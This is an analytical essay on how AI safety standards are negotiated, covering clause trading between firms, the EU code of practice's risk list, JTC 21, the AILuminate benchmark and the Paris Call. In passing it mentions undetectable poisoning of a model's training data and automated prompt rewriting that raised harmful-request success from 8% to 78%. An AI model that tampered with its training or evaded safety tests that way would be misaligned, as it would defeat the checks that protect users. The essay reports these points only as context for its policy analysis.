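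A narrow standard can still be useful. In a comment on the post by O'Keefe and colleagues, a researcher who had written an earlier report on AI standards argued that standards mostly spread good practice from the leading companies to everyone else, and rarely change what the leaders do. A clause that seems weak to a frontier developer could therefore improve safety at a company with no safeguards.

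### Trading one clause for another

Suppose the committee considers a second clause, which requires both companies to join a shared register of fraudulent customers. The cost, possible loss and reduction in risk are the same as before, but this time B puts the yearly chance of a huge fraud at 1% and A puts it at 0.1%.

| Expected gain per year | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Warning system alone | $30 million | −$15 million |
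| Fraud register alone | −$15 million | $30 million |
| Both | $15 million | $15 million |

Each clause would fail on its own, but both companies would accept the two together. The deal is possible because the companies have different priorities. If they agreed about both risks, they would have nothing to trade.

Whether the trade does any good depends on why the estimates differ. If A runs more agents and B has more customers it knows little about, both could be right about their own risks, and each would then gain $15 million a year. But if they face the same risks, at least one of them must be wrong about each clause. If the higher estimate is right both times, each company gains $60 million a year. If the lower estimate is right both times, both clauses are wasteful and each company loses $30 million a year.

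Such trades can easily fail when there are many parties. A third company that put each risk at 0.1% would expect to lose $30 million a year on the package, and could block it if it had enough support. Even A and B would have to reject the package if each had only $30 million a year for compliance, because the two safeguards together cost $40 million a year.

Negotiating the clauses separately can also prevent a trade. If the committee adopts the warning system this year and leaves the register until next year, A will then have no financial reason to support the register. B can foresee this and block the warning system now. Farrell and Simcoe give this kind of commitment problem as one reason log-rolling (trading support on one issue for support on another) can fail in standards bodies.

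A member who rejects a risk outright is harder to bargain with, though it could still accept this trade. If B thought an attack was impossible, it would count the warning system as a $20 million loss but still gain $10 million overall from the package. But B might think the clause itself does harm. Critics who see work on improbable catastrophes as a harmful distraction, for example, may refuse to endorse such a clause whatever they get in return.

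In principle, A could pay B to accept the warning system. A payment of $20 million a year would leave A $10 million ahead and B $5 million ahead. Farrell and Simcoe explain that standards bodies discourage such payments because the payments could break antitrust law and encourage companies to submit weak proposals in the hope of being paid to drop them. A company on a safety committee could similarly exaggerate its doubts about a risk to get a better deal.

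Trades can also hurt members who take no part in them. Casella and Macé (2020), in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, describe an example that Riker and Brams published in 1973. Three people vote on six proposals by majority rule, and each proposal has two supporters and one opponent. If all six pass, each person gains 2 points. But any two people can agree to vote down two proposals, one that each strongly dislikes. Each trader gains 2 points from the deal, and the person left out loses 6. If all three pairs make such a deal, all six proposals fail. Each person gains 4 points from two of the deals and loses 6 from the third, ending with 0 points instead of 2.

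This couldn't happen if every proposal needed unanimous support, because each of the six would fail on its own and everyone would accept the whole package. Consensus falls between majority rule and unanimity, so two large groups of companies could still make a deal at the expense of a small one. They could also trade away a safeguard that protects the public, who may have no representative on the committee.

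Casella and Macé conclude that vote trading is typically inefficient. They find it more promising to give each voter a fixed number of votes to spread across several decisions. With two votes each, A could put both on the warning system and B could put both on the register, and both clauses would pass without a deal. A committee could use this method to choose which risks to cover, even if it still needed consensus on the final text.

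### Evidence from compatibility standards

Most economic research on standards committees concerns compatibility standards, which let different companies' products work together. Farrell and Saloner (1988) used a theoretical model in *Coordination through Committees and Markets* to compare a committee with a market in which one company commits to a design and others follow. The committee was slower but more likely to produce a common standard, and it did better overall even accounting for the delay. The committee did better still when members could also go ahead alone during negotiations. A developer that publicly adopts a safeguard while a committee is still arguing would be doing something similar.

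Farrell and Simcoe model the negotiations as a war of attrition. Two companies each back a design and hold out until one gives in. Neither knows how good the other's design is, but the company with the better one is willing to wait longer, so the better design wins after a costly delay. The length of the delay depends on how much each company wants its own design to win, which they measure as vested interest:

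v = (W − L) / L

W is the winner's share of the benefits and L is the loser's. If the winner gets 60% and the loser 40%, vested interest (v) is 0.5. If the winner gets two-thirds and the loser one-third, v is 1, and each company waits twice as long before giving in. When v is high enough, tossing a coin at the start can be better than waiting for the better design to win.

Farrell and Simcoe suggest that a neutral member with a tie-breaking vote could improve on both methods. A model by the economists Bonatti and Rantakari gives less support for using a neutral referee, because in it people propose more extreme projects when an impartial outsider will choose between them. Deadlines for counteroffers help in that model.

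*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) examines 2,601 drafts that IETF committees considered between 1993 and 2003, as the internet became a big business. It measures each committee's commercial interest with a "suit-to-beard" ratio, the percentage of email domains on its mailing list that belonged to commercial organisations. It then compares proposed standards with informational and experimental documents, which go through the same process but nobody has to follow. Companies have little reason to fight over those documents, so they show how much delay would have occurred without such fights.

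Each extra percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time it took to agree on a standard. Commercial participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies a delay of nearly eight months. The average proposed standard took 774 days. Comparing documents from the same committee gave a smaller effect of 5.4 days per point.

Proposals with an academic or non-profit author took about five months longer, perhaps because these authors had less to offer in a compromise. If the same is true of AI committees, academics and non-profits may find it harder than companies to get their priorities into a standard.

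Besides the delays, more than a third of the drafts expired without publication, and IETF participants regarded many of these as failed standards. One protocol went through 48 revisions as a proposed standard and ended up as an informational document, which companies could ignore.

Simcoe's study is good evidence that conflicts of interest slow committees. It is weaker evidence about disagreement over risk priorities, because the members were mostly fighting over whose technology would win, and engineers who agree on all the facts can still want their own employer's design.

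### Free-riding on safety standards

Companies that disagree about compatibility have a reason to settle that companies that disagree about safety often lack. Farrell and Simcoe assume that both companies would rather have either design than no standard. Company B, however, would rather have no standard than the warning system, so it loses nothing by holding out.

Companies also have a strong reason to follow a compatibility standard once it exists, because a phone that can't connect to the network won't sell. Simcoe calls such standards self-enforcing. But a company may be tempted to ignore a safety standard because it can benefit from a rival's safeguards without paying for its own.

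Suppose two developers agree completely about a risk. Each developer's models have a 0.3% chance per year of causing a disaster, and a disaster at either developer would cost each of them $10 billion because customers would stop trusting AI. A safeguard costs $20 million a year and halves the risk from the installing developer's models. Each installation is therefore worth $15 million a year to each developer, but the developer that installs it pays the full $20 million.

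| Gain per year | Second developer installs it | Second developer does not |
|---|---|---|
| First developer installs it | Both gain $10 million | First loses $5 million, second gains $15 million |
| First developer does not | First gains $15 million, second loses $5 million | Neither gains |

Each developer is $5 million better off without the safeguard, whatever the other does, but both would be $10 million better off if both installed it than if neither did. They could easily agree to a clause requiring it, but each would then have a reason to cheat unless someone checked. The deal between companies A and B has the same weakness, because each could save $15 million a year by quietly dropping the safeguard it never wanted.

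*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that a legal mandate might increase frontier AI companies' own profits, because a disaster comparable to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident could damage the whole industry. The paper lists differing worldviews among the obstacles to voluntary coordination, but it also lists mistrust between competitors, antitrust law and the difficulty of making credible promises, which would remain even if the companies resolved their disagreement.

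A clause can also fail because the harm falls on people outside the companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of AI-generated intimate images, where much of the harm falls on the victims. In the warning-system example, suppose only $3 billion of the $10 billion loss fell on company A and its customers bore the rest. The system would then be worth $15 million a year to A, so A would vote against it even though it thought an attack quite likely. Someone who saw only the vote might wrongly conclude that A doubted the risk.

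Competition doesn't always reduce spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that supplies a language model to several competing deployers. The deployers generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The developer may invest too little, because it isn't fully paid for the benefits its safety work creates. Deployers might therefore want a standard to put more duties on developers, even if everyone ranked the risks the same way.

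Whether companies hold back also depends on the size of the risk they share. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the leading company gets ahead of safety research, both companies face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. The companies race when this risk is low, but restraint is in each company's own interest when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible.

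A standard could be especially useful in the middle range, where each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that cooperation may not start unless the parties know that they share a concern. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their latest capabilities for a while, because one could build a lead before its rival responds. Both companies in their model know how large the risk is. If they disagreed, the company that thought the risk was low might see no reason to slow down.

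### Which disagreements evidence can settle

Company B could instead value the warning system at $5 million because it agrees that the yearly chance of an attack is 1% but thinks the system would reduce that chance by only a twentieth. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models a similar disagreement, in which developers have different beliefs about how much safety a given investment buys. The committee could test the system's effect by running simulated attacks with and without it.

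Evidence about the probability of a rare attack is harder to get. Ten years without an attack would be about 90% likely if the yearly chance were 1% and 99% likely if it were 0.1%, so seeing none in that time would hardly help the committee decide who was right.

Near misses could settle the question sooner. Suppose both companies agree that one serious attempt in 50 succeeds. A should then expect about two attempts in four years, while B should expect one every 20 years. The chance of four years without an attempt would be about 14% if A were right and 82% if B were right. Four such years would therefore be fairly strong evidence for B, provided companies reported their near misses honestly.

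Other disagreements would remain even if the companies agreed on every probability. Suppose an attack would kill 1,000 of each company's customers, and both companies put its yearly chance at 0.3%. The warning system would halve that chance, saving an average of 1.5 of each company's customers a year at about $13 million per life. A company willing to spend $15 million to save a life would support the clause, and one willing to spend $10 million would not. More data about attacks would not establish how much a life is worth, so somebody has to decide, and there is a good case for giving the public a say.

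*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) tries to measure how common these kinds of disagreement are. It uses language models to break down the arguments about AI that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast, then compares optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, 40% of the underlying disagreements were about what causes what, 26% about forecasts, 19% about current facts and 11% about values. On jobs, 48% were about forecasts, 38% about causes and 7% about values.

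Koçak and colleagues conclude that research and tests can narrow disagreements about causes, and that people can update their forecasts as evidence arrives. When people disagree about values or definitions, they need to negotiate, or each side needs to restate its position in terms the other accepts. But evidence may arrive too slowly for a committee with a deadline. Debate may not help either: in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, eight weeks of it barely changed the sceptics' views.

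The podcast results probably understate the role of values in standard-setting, because guests can argue about whether AI is dangerous without saying how much danger is acceptable, while a committee has to decide that whenever it sets a threshold. The results also depend on how well the language models sorted the arguments. Two human reviewers checked how the models extracted 200 arguments and had no reservations about 196 of them, but this check did not cover how the models classified the disagreements.

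Values mattered more in debates about AI and human relationships, where they accounted for about a third of disagreements. In one comparison, Eugenia Kuyda, founder of the companion app Replika, argued that conversations with AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute the measured benefits but considered real human contact better. A committee could agree on how to measure loneliness among users of companion apps and still disagree about whether a lower score means the app is good for them.

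## What happened when risk lists and standards were negotiated

Figures for what each side in a negotiation stands to gain are rarely available, but drafts, objections and signatures can show what people argued about and what they gave up. Four recent attempts to write shared rules or tests for AI left some of this evidence, and they made decisions in different ways. A European standards committee and a benchmarking consortium needed consensus. For the EU's code of practice, 13 appointed experts consulted widely and then wrote the text themselves. The Paris Call needed agreement only from those who chose to sign it.

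### How the EU code arrived at four mandatory risks

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. Developers that don't sign it must find another way to show that they comply, according to TechInformed.

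The 13 experts chaired four working groups, one of them under Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the *International AI Safety Report*. Hundreds of people from companies, universities and civil society took part, and developers had their own workshops with the chairs. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) reports 427 submissions to the opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second.

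The first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, in November 2024, listed six systemic risks. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) listed five and treated automated AI research as part of the loss of human oversight. The third draft and the final text (reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page) require every signatory to assess only four.

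| Risk | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Must assess | Must assess | Must assess |
| Large cyberattacks | Must assess | Must assess | Must assess |
| Harmful manipulation | Must assess | Must assess | Must assess |
| Loss of control or oversight | Must assess | Must assess | Must assess |
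| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Must assess | Consider where appropriate | Must consider |
| Loss of privacy | Must consider | Consider where appropriate | Must consider |
| Concentration of power | Not listed | Not listed | Must consider |

A developer that "must consider" a risk has to include it when looking for possible systemic risks. If the developer concludes that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk of that kind, it need not analyse the risk further.

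A risk's definition could also change while the risk stayed on the list. In the second draft, manipulation mainly meant election interference and distorted public debate. The third draft described it as distorting people's decisions, with large-scale fraud as one example, and the final text again mentioned harm to democratic processes. Supporting the heading therefore meant supporting a somewhat different duty in each version.

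### Why discrimination left the mandatory list

The chairs said the risks they removed were serious but "better addressed" by other parts of the AI Act or by other laws, such as those on data protection and online platforms. They also wanted the list to focus on risks specific to the most advanced models. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters argued that developers can't know everything people will do with a general-purpose model, so the companies that build applications on it should be responsible for violations of rights.

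The argument about advanced models comes from the Act, which defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Read strictly, this definition excludes harms that a much weaker model could also cause. For example, a small, old model can reject job applicants because of their names, but it probably can't run a large cyberattack alone.

The digital rights group CDT disagreed in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). It pointed out that the Act's definition of systemic risk also mentions fundamental rights, and argued that an advanced model can spread an existing harm much further because many applications depend on it. It also cited research in which larger models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. If that result holds generally, some discrimination increases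 with capability and would meet the drafters' condition.

CDT's reply to the claim that other laws cover discrimination was more detailed:

- The EU's platform law requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- The AI Act requires fundamental rights impact assessments only from public authorities and some private organisations.
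- A company that builds a high-risk system must manage only the risks that it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by providing technical information.

Suppose a software company builds a tool for sorting job applications on a developer's general-purpose model, and the model gives lower scores to applicants who write in a certain dialect. The company can test for this and adjust its tool, but it can't retrain the model. The developer could, but under the third draft it might never have looked for the problem. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, made a similar point when it compared general-purpose models to car engines, which regulators hold to safety standards without certifying every car that uses them.

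The analogy supports giving developers some duties, but it doesn't show how many. An engineer can measure an engine's emissions on a test bench, but the harm from a biased model depends on whether someone uses it to write poems or choose tenants. There is a good case for testing both the model and the application.

CDT got one detail wrong when it wrote that the third draft left out environmental risk altogether. The draft lists risk to the environment among the risks to consider where appropriate.

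Both sides accepted that discrimination is serious. They mostly disagreed about what the law means by "specific" and who should do the work. They also disagreed about priority, because mandatory risks received more attention. The third draft required developers to define an unacceptable level for each of the four mandatory risks, and outside assessors only had to examine the risks a developer had selected. In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil society groups warned that application builders might also receive no information about the other risks.

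The mandatory list is almost the reverse of large developers' public documents, which mention discrimination far more often than misalignment. It is much more like frontier developers' safety frameworks.

Immature methods for measuring discrimination don't explain its removal well. The second draft included discrimination in its list of risks, which were chosen partly on whether anyone had shown how to assess them and whether developers could do so. The third draft removed both discrimination and these practical criteria.

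### What commercial pressure can explain

Developers had an interest in a shorter list because each mandatory risk brings more testing and more evidence that a regulator or court could use against them. The third draft also reduced their work or exposure in other ways. It removed numerical performance indicators and a fixed six-month cycle for repeating evaluations. The second draft had required developers to publish redacted versions of their safety frameworks and model reports by default, but the third required publication only where it was necessary to assess or reduce risks.

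Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, told the privacy professionals' association IAPP that model providers "obtained important concessions" in the final text. He also said that parliamentarians had secured important provisions on fundamental rights. He and other members accused the Commission of allowing last-minute removals of public transparency measures and weaker provisions on risk assessment.

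Commercial pressure can't explain every change. The third draft also strengthened the requirement for independent assessment before release, which many developers would find expensive and intrusive. The chairs gave plausible technical reasons for some of the cuts. They removed several performance indicators because companies could game them, and they asked developers to forecast dangerous capabilities instead of levels of risk because capabilities are easier to predict.

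The consultation submissions could help distinguish between these explanations. The legal reason would look more sincere if developers had argued from the start that discrimination did not fit the legal definition, and more like a pretext if they had first complained about costs and only later adopted the legal argument. Whether developers have since shared their bias test results with application builders is also evidence, because a developer that sincerely thinks those builders should deal with discrimination has good reason to share them.

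### A common list without a common limit

An earlier version of the code would have made signatories' limits easier to compare by requiring them to define levels of risk on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". The chairs removed that requirement, explaining that it contradicted the freedom to define those levels in different ways. Under the final text, each developer describes and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the European Commission, can read the justification.

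Two developers could therefore both test for cyberattacks and set very different limits, as developers already do in their own safety policies. They agree that large cyberattacks are a serious risk but disagree about method and how much harm is acceptable. Under a single scale, they would have had to settle at least part of that disagreement or show the public how large it was.

### Who signed and who refused

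The chairs finished the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in early July 2025, about two months after the legal deadline. Euronews (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. The European Commission lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI.

| Choice | Companies | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others | Various |
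| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI | Supports AI safety but considers the rest "overreach" |
| Signed nothing | Meta | The code restricts innovation |

No Chinese developer was on the initial list of signatories. xAI accepted the safety and security chapter, which lists the systemic risks, but refused the chapters on transparency and copyright, which concern documentation and training data. The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* explains that those two chapters apply to all general-purpose developers. If xAI had been acting on doubts about the risks, we would expect it to have refused the safety chapter and accepted the other two.

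Meta's refusal to sign is harder to interpret. Its 2025 framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, so it agreed with the code about at least two of the four risks. It may have objected to the other two, to the copyright rules or to European regulation in general. Meta must still follow the law, which applies to developers whether or not they sign the code.

Developers have a reason to sign the code that has little to do with their views on risk. It offers a clearer route to compliance with the rules on general-purpose models, so a developer that thinks loss of control is very unlikely might still sign. The AI Office gained the power to enforce those rules on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026).

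The law also still covers fundamental rights. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), summarising a Commission announcement, lists threats to fundamental rights among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must address, alongside cybersecurity, manipulation and loss of control. The AI Office could therefore ask a signatory why it decided that discrimination was not a systemic risk of its model. How often it asks will show whether "must consider" has much practical effect.

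### Product safety and fundamental rights at JTC 21

The code covers general-purpose models. For AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring, credit and medical devices, the AI Act relies on standards from JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC. National standards bodies send the experts who do most of the drafting. A company that follows an officially recognised standard can presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, so anyone who sells these systems has a strong interest in the wording.

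According to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, the AI Act is a product safety law that depends heavily on standards. European committees have long written standards for toys, lifts and machines. A standard for a heater can set a maximum surface temperature that any competent laboratory can measure. But the committee writing standards for the AI Act also has to address risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination, which can't be measured with a physical instrument.

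Suppose a hiring system receives applications from 100 men, 50 of whom are qualified, and 100 women, 30 of whom are qualified. If it selected exactly the qualified applicants, it would choose 50% of the men and 30% of the women. A committee could call this fair because the system treats equally qualified people alike. If the committee instead required a 40% selection rate for both groups, the employer would have to reject ten qualified men and select ten unqualified women. Someone could still defend that rule, for instance if women had less access to the training needed to qualify.

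More accurate tests wouldn't show which rule the committee should choose. Some members might argue that a technical committee shouldn't make that choice, because elected lawmakers and courts usually decide what equality requires.

A related problem is that "risk" can mean different things. ISO's general guidance on risk management defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and a company applying that definition will usually think of its own objectives, while the AI Act is concerned with harm to people. A biased hiring tool that nobody ever challenges could be a small risk to the employer but a large one to applicants. A standard that let companies manage only risks to themselves would leave out much of the harm the Act is meant to prevent.

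CDT notes that the Act lets the Commission write its own specifications if the committee's standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. So a group that blocks a clause on discrimination may delay a rule on the subject, but it can't be sure of avoiding one.

### Missed dates and a later law

The Commission asked for the standards by 30 April 2025, and JTC 21 missed that date. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to finish the work by late 2026. Under these measures, a draft that passed its public enquiry vote could skip the usual final vote, and small groups of experts would complete the most delayed drafts.

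Lawmakers then delayed the rules for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027, Xinhua reports. Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products will follow in August 2028. In late 2026, the AI Office was already questioning general-purpose developers, but the high-risk rules that JTC 21's standards are meant to support were still at least a year away.

Slow procedure partly explains the missed dates, as the decision to skip a vote implies. By comparison, the code's chairs took nine months and did not need a committee's consensus, so an objection from CDT or Meta could not hold up the text. Their job was also easier in one respect, because they let each developer define acceptable risk, whereas a product standard should help a company and a regulator reach the same answer.

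A shortage of experts may also have contributed to the delay at JTC 21, since few people understand all three of machine learning, European rights law and standards drafting. The code's chairs complained of a similar shortage at the AI Office, where they wanted the AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff and the full team implementing the Act to 200. But they were mainly concerned with enforcing and updating the code, so their complaint is only weak evidence about the delay.

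Companies could also benefit from delay, though that doesn't show that any of them caused it. A company that hasn't prepared for the high-risk rules gains more than a year to do so, but one that has already paid for compliance may lose its advantage over less careful competitors.

If voting rules were the main obstacle, skipping a vote should speed up easy and difficult drafts by about the same amount. If the problem was measurement or disagreement about rights, the committee should finish its management standards well before those that specify tests for bias or accuracy. The first draft to reach public enquiry, in October 2025, covered quality management, which fits the second prediction. But one draft isn't much evidence, and it may have come first because standards committees already know quality management well.

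If companies were deliberately delaying the work, we would expect them to object mostly to clauses that are expensive to follow, and to keep objecting after the committee had fixed the problem they raised. The best way to check would be to sort the committee's comment records by employer and clause. The records could also show whether employers agreed that a risk belonged in the standard but disagreed about who should pay to control it.

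### Twelve hazards in AILuminate

MLCommons, an association best known for measuring the speed of AI hardware and software, developed a shared risk list for AILuminate, its benchmark of how chatbots respond to requests for harmful material. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a working group that chose the hazards by consensus. Anyone could join, though most members were researchers and engineers. Contributors came from organisations including Google, Meta, NVIDIA, Intel and many universities.

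The group agreed on 12 hazards:

| Group | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Physical | Violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; suicide and self-harm; indiscriminate weapons |
| Nonphysical | Intellectual property; defamation; nonviolent crimes; hate; privacy |
| Contextual | Specialised advice; sexual content |

AILuminate's list overlaps only partly with the EU's four mandatory risks. Both include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and AILuminate counts hacking as a nonviolent crime. But AILuminate has no category for loss of control, which would be hard to test by sending a chatbot one message and reading one reply. A test's format can therefore limit which risks it covers, even if its designers worry about others.

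The group made agreement easier by marking two hazards as contextual. A children's education company can test for sexual content, while the maker of an adult fiction app can leave that category out. The two companies don't need to agree on whether sexual content is harmful in general.

The group also did not have to rank the hazards, because it gave each one the same number of test prompts. The official test has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each hazard. If a chatbot's only failures are 20 unsafe answers about weapons, its overall failure rate is 20 / 12,000, or 0.17%. A chatbot whose only failures are 20 defamatory answers gets the same rate, though most people would consider the first more dangerous. Buyers can look at the separate grade for each hazard, but the overall grade weights all 12 equally.

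### Grades that avoid a safety threshold

AILuminate mostly avoids specifying how much failure is acceptable. It divides a chatbot's rate of unsafe answers by that of a reference system:

S* = chatbot's unsafe rate / reference system's unsafe rate

The reference is the worse of the scores from the two best-scoring systems with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights. A ratio to this reference of 0.5 or less earns "Very Good", between 0.5 and 1.5 "Good", from 1.5 up to 3 "Fair", and 3 or more "Poor". Only "Excellent" has an absolute limit, at 0.1% unsafe answers.

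If the reference fails on 2% of prompts and a chatbot fails on 1.2%, the ratio is 0.6 and the chatbot is graded "Good". If better small models later bring the reference down to 0.6%, the same chatbot's ratio rises to 2 and its grade drops to "Fair". Grading against a reference encourages improvement without requiring the group to agree on a safe failure rate. A hospital must still decide for itself whether 1.2% is safe enough for its patients.

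### What AILuminate left out

The first version did not test for bias, environmental impact, the accuracy of medical advice or attacks by experts. It also left out hazards that develop over a long conversation.

Ghosh and colleagues call environmental impact "untestable", which is reasonable for a benchmark that evaluates only chatbots' answers. The benchmark also omits bias, even though MLCommons supported a separate study of how to test it. To make the problem manageable, the researchers in that study began with stereotypes about men and women in American English. They send a chatbot two prompts that differ only in gender, then compare how positive or negative the answers are. This could detect a chatbot that encourages boys but discourages girls, though it would miss many other kinds of discrimination.

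Immature measurement is a convincing explanation here, since people who doubted that bias mattered would have little reason to develop a test for it. Fear of liability is less convincing, because the group included intellectual property and defamation, which can both lead to expensive lawsuits against developers. If members keep finding reasons to exclude the bias test once it works well enough to use, commercial interest will become a more likely explanation.

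The treatment of medical advice is easier to criticise. Evaluators check only whether the advice comes with a disclaimer, not whether it is true. The pharmacy chatbot that gives the wrong dose would pass if it also told the customer to consult a professional. There is a practical reason for the rule, since checking accuracy would require medical experts and regular updates. But developers can add a disclaimer very easily, and the rule doesn't measure accuracy, which is likely to be a hospital or pharmacy's main worry.

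Even the hazards on the list are still hard to measure. An ensemble of AI models judges the answers and errs towards calling safe answers unsafe, and the margin of error on a chatbot's score can cover more than one grade. In a related study of expert attacks, automated rewriting raised the success rate of harmful prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. A good AILuminate grade is therefore much better evidence of how safely a chatbot responds to ordinary users than of how it responds to skilled criminals.

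The process also had no public comment period, and its guidelines followed American cultural norms. Even an open working group favours people whose employers let them spend time on it, so its consensus may not reflect what other users would choose.

### How developers use safety benchmarks

MLCommons can test some models through the interfaces that developers sell to customers, so a model's presence in the results doesn't show that its developer uses AILuminate to make decisions.

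Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who build AI safety benchmarks, four of them in industry. For their own safety evaluations, those in industry used internal tests, deliberate attempts to break the system, user logs and feedback, not published benchmarks. One said that companies often publicise benchmarks for public relations, and another did not know whether anyone had adopted their published benchmark.

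The five interviews suggest that a company may endorse a shared test in public but make release decisions with private tests that reflect its own priorities. The interviewees were not asked to assess AILuminate, and five interviews can't establish how widely companies use it.

The interviews also show why better measurement might not end disagreement. A mental health researcher said even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counts as harm, despite group discussions and several rounds of labelling. Some of Li and colleagues' participants saw such disagreement as error to reduce, while others thought it reflected real differences in values. Where values differ, someone has to choose whose judgement the benchmark follows.

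### The Paris Call and its missing limits

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security asked for much less technical detail. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it on 9 November 2026, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised both outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

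The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Call. Disagreement about risk is an especially weak explanation for Google's absence, because Google had signed the whole EU code, which contains more detailed duties. Signing the code helps Google comply with a law that applies to it anyway, while signing the Call would mainly bring goodwill. Google may also have objected to particular wording or seen little benefit in another promise.

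Signatories with different views of a model can make the same promise to use outside testers "where appropriate." One could invite them before every major release, while another could do so only when its own staff found something alarming. Incident alerts are easier to agree on because a company can report a serious failure without accepting a rival's estimate of how likely another is. The signatories would still need to agree on which incidents are serious.

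The missing limits could reflect disagreement about acceptable risk, fear of giving competitors an advantage, governments' reluctance to bind their own companies, or a shortage of time. The signed text doesn't show which of these reasons applied, because it would look the same whether negotiators rejected a limit or nobody proposed one. Earlier drafts would help, especially if they contained a number or deadline that negotiators later removed. It would also help to ask each signatory privately what limit it would accept if all its competitors had to accept it too. If their answers were close, competition would be a better explanation for the missing limits than disagreement about risk.

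## Standards that do not need agreement on priorities

The Paris Call sets no common limit on risk, so its signatories didn't have to agree on one. Other kinds of standard can impose firmer duties on organisations that rank risks differently, though each still requires agreement on something else.

### Process standards

A committee can avoid ranking risks by letting every organisation rank its own. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, takes this approach. An organisation that adopts the standard assesses its own AI risks, decides which to treat first and chooses safeguards from a list of controls. It must also write a statement that lists every control and justifies including it or leaving it out, as Saeri and colleagues explain in their study of large companies. An outside auditor can then certify the organisation's management system.

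NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance with no certification. It describes 72 subcategories of good practice under four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. Other groups can adapt it to a particular technology, as a centre at the University of California, Berkeley, has done for general-purpose AI and AI agents.

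A process standard still requires agreement on what good management involves. That agreement is fairly easy to reach, because a frontier developer and a hospital can both accept that somebody senior should be responsible for AI risks and that staff should keep records.

The main weakness is that two organisations can follow the same standard but protect people against different risks. Suppose two companies sell software that summarises patient notes. The first considers omitted allergies its biggest risk and tests every new version on 10,000 old records. The second worries most about leaks, so it spends its budget on encryption and writes that further accuracy tests are unnecessary because doctors check the summaries. An auditor could certify both companies. The second company's product might omit far more allergies, and a hospital couldn't tell that from the certificate.

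Checking how a model was developed can still reveal dangers that a test of the finished model would miss. Regulators inspect drug factories for a similar reason. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an attacker who tampers with a model's training data in a way that nobody can detect in the final model. An auditor who examines how the company collected and protected its data has a better chance of finding the problem.

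The value of a certificate also depends on who issues it. Gupta (2024), in *Industry AI “Standards” May Be a Good Band-Aid*, describes auditing organisations that use their own criteria to certify AI companies, and suggests that governments could accredit these auditors. Accreditation would make certificates more consistent, but each company would still choose its priorities under ISO/IEC 42001.

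### A common minimum that companies may exceed

A minimum standard sets the least that any company may do and lets more worried companies do more. Suppose three companies sell software that summarises medical notes, and they would accept at most 1, 5 and 20 omitted allergies per 10,000 summaries. All three can support a legal maximum of 20, because the two stricter companies can keep their own limits. The rule would change nothing at these companies, but it would force a fourth company with 60 omissions per 10,000 to improve.

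The minimum therefore tends to settle at the level preferred by the least cautious member that can block it. A maximum of 5 would prevent more harm, but the third company would have to concede.

All of them also need the same unit and the same test. If each patient has five summaries, a product that omits an allergy from 1 in 10,000 summaries could affect up to 5 in 10,000 patients. Two companies could report very different figures for the same product if one counts summaries and the other counts patients. For cyberattacks, the simulated 32-step attack that Anterola and colleagues propose would give frontier developers a shared test.

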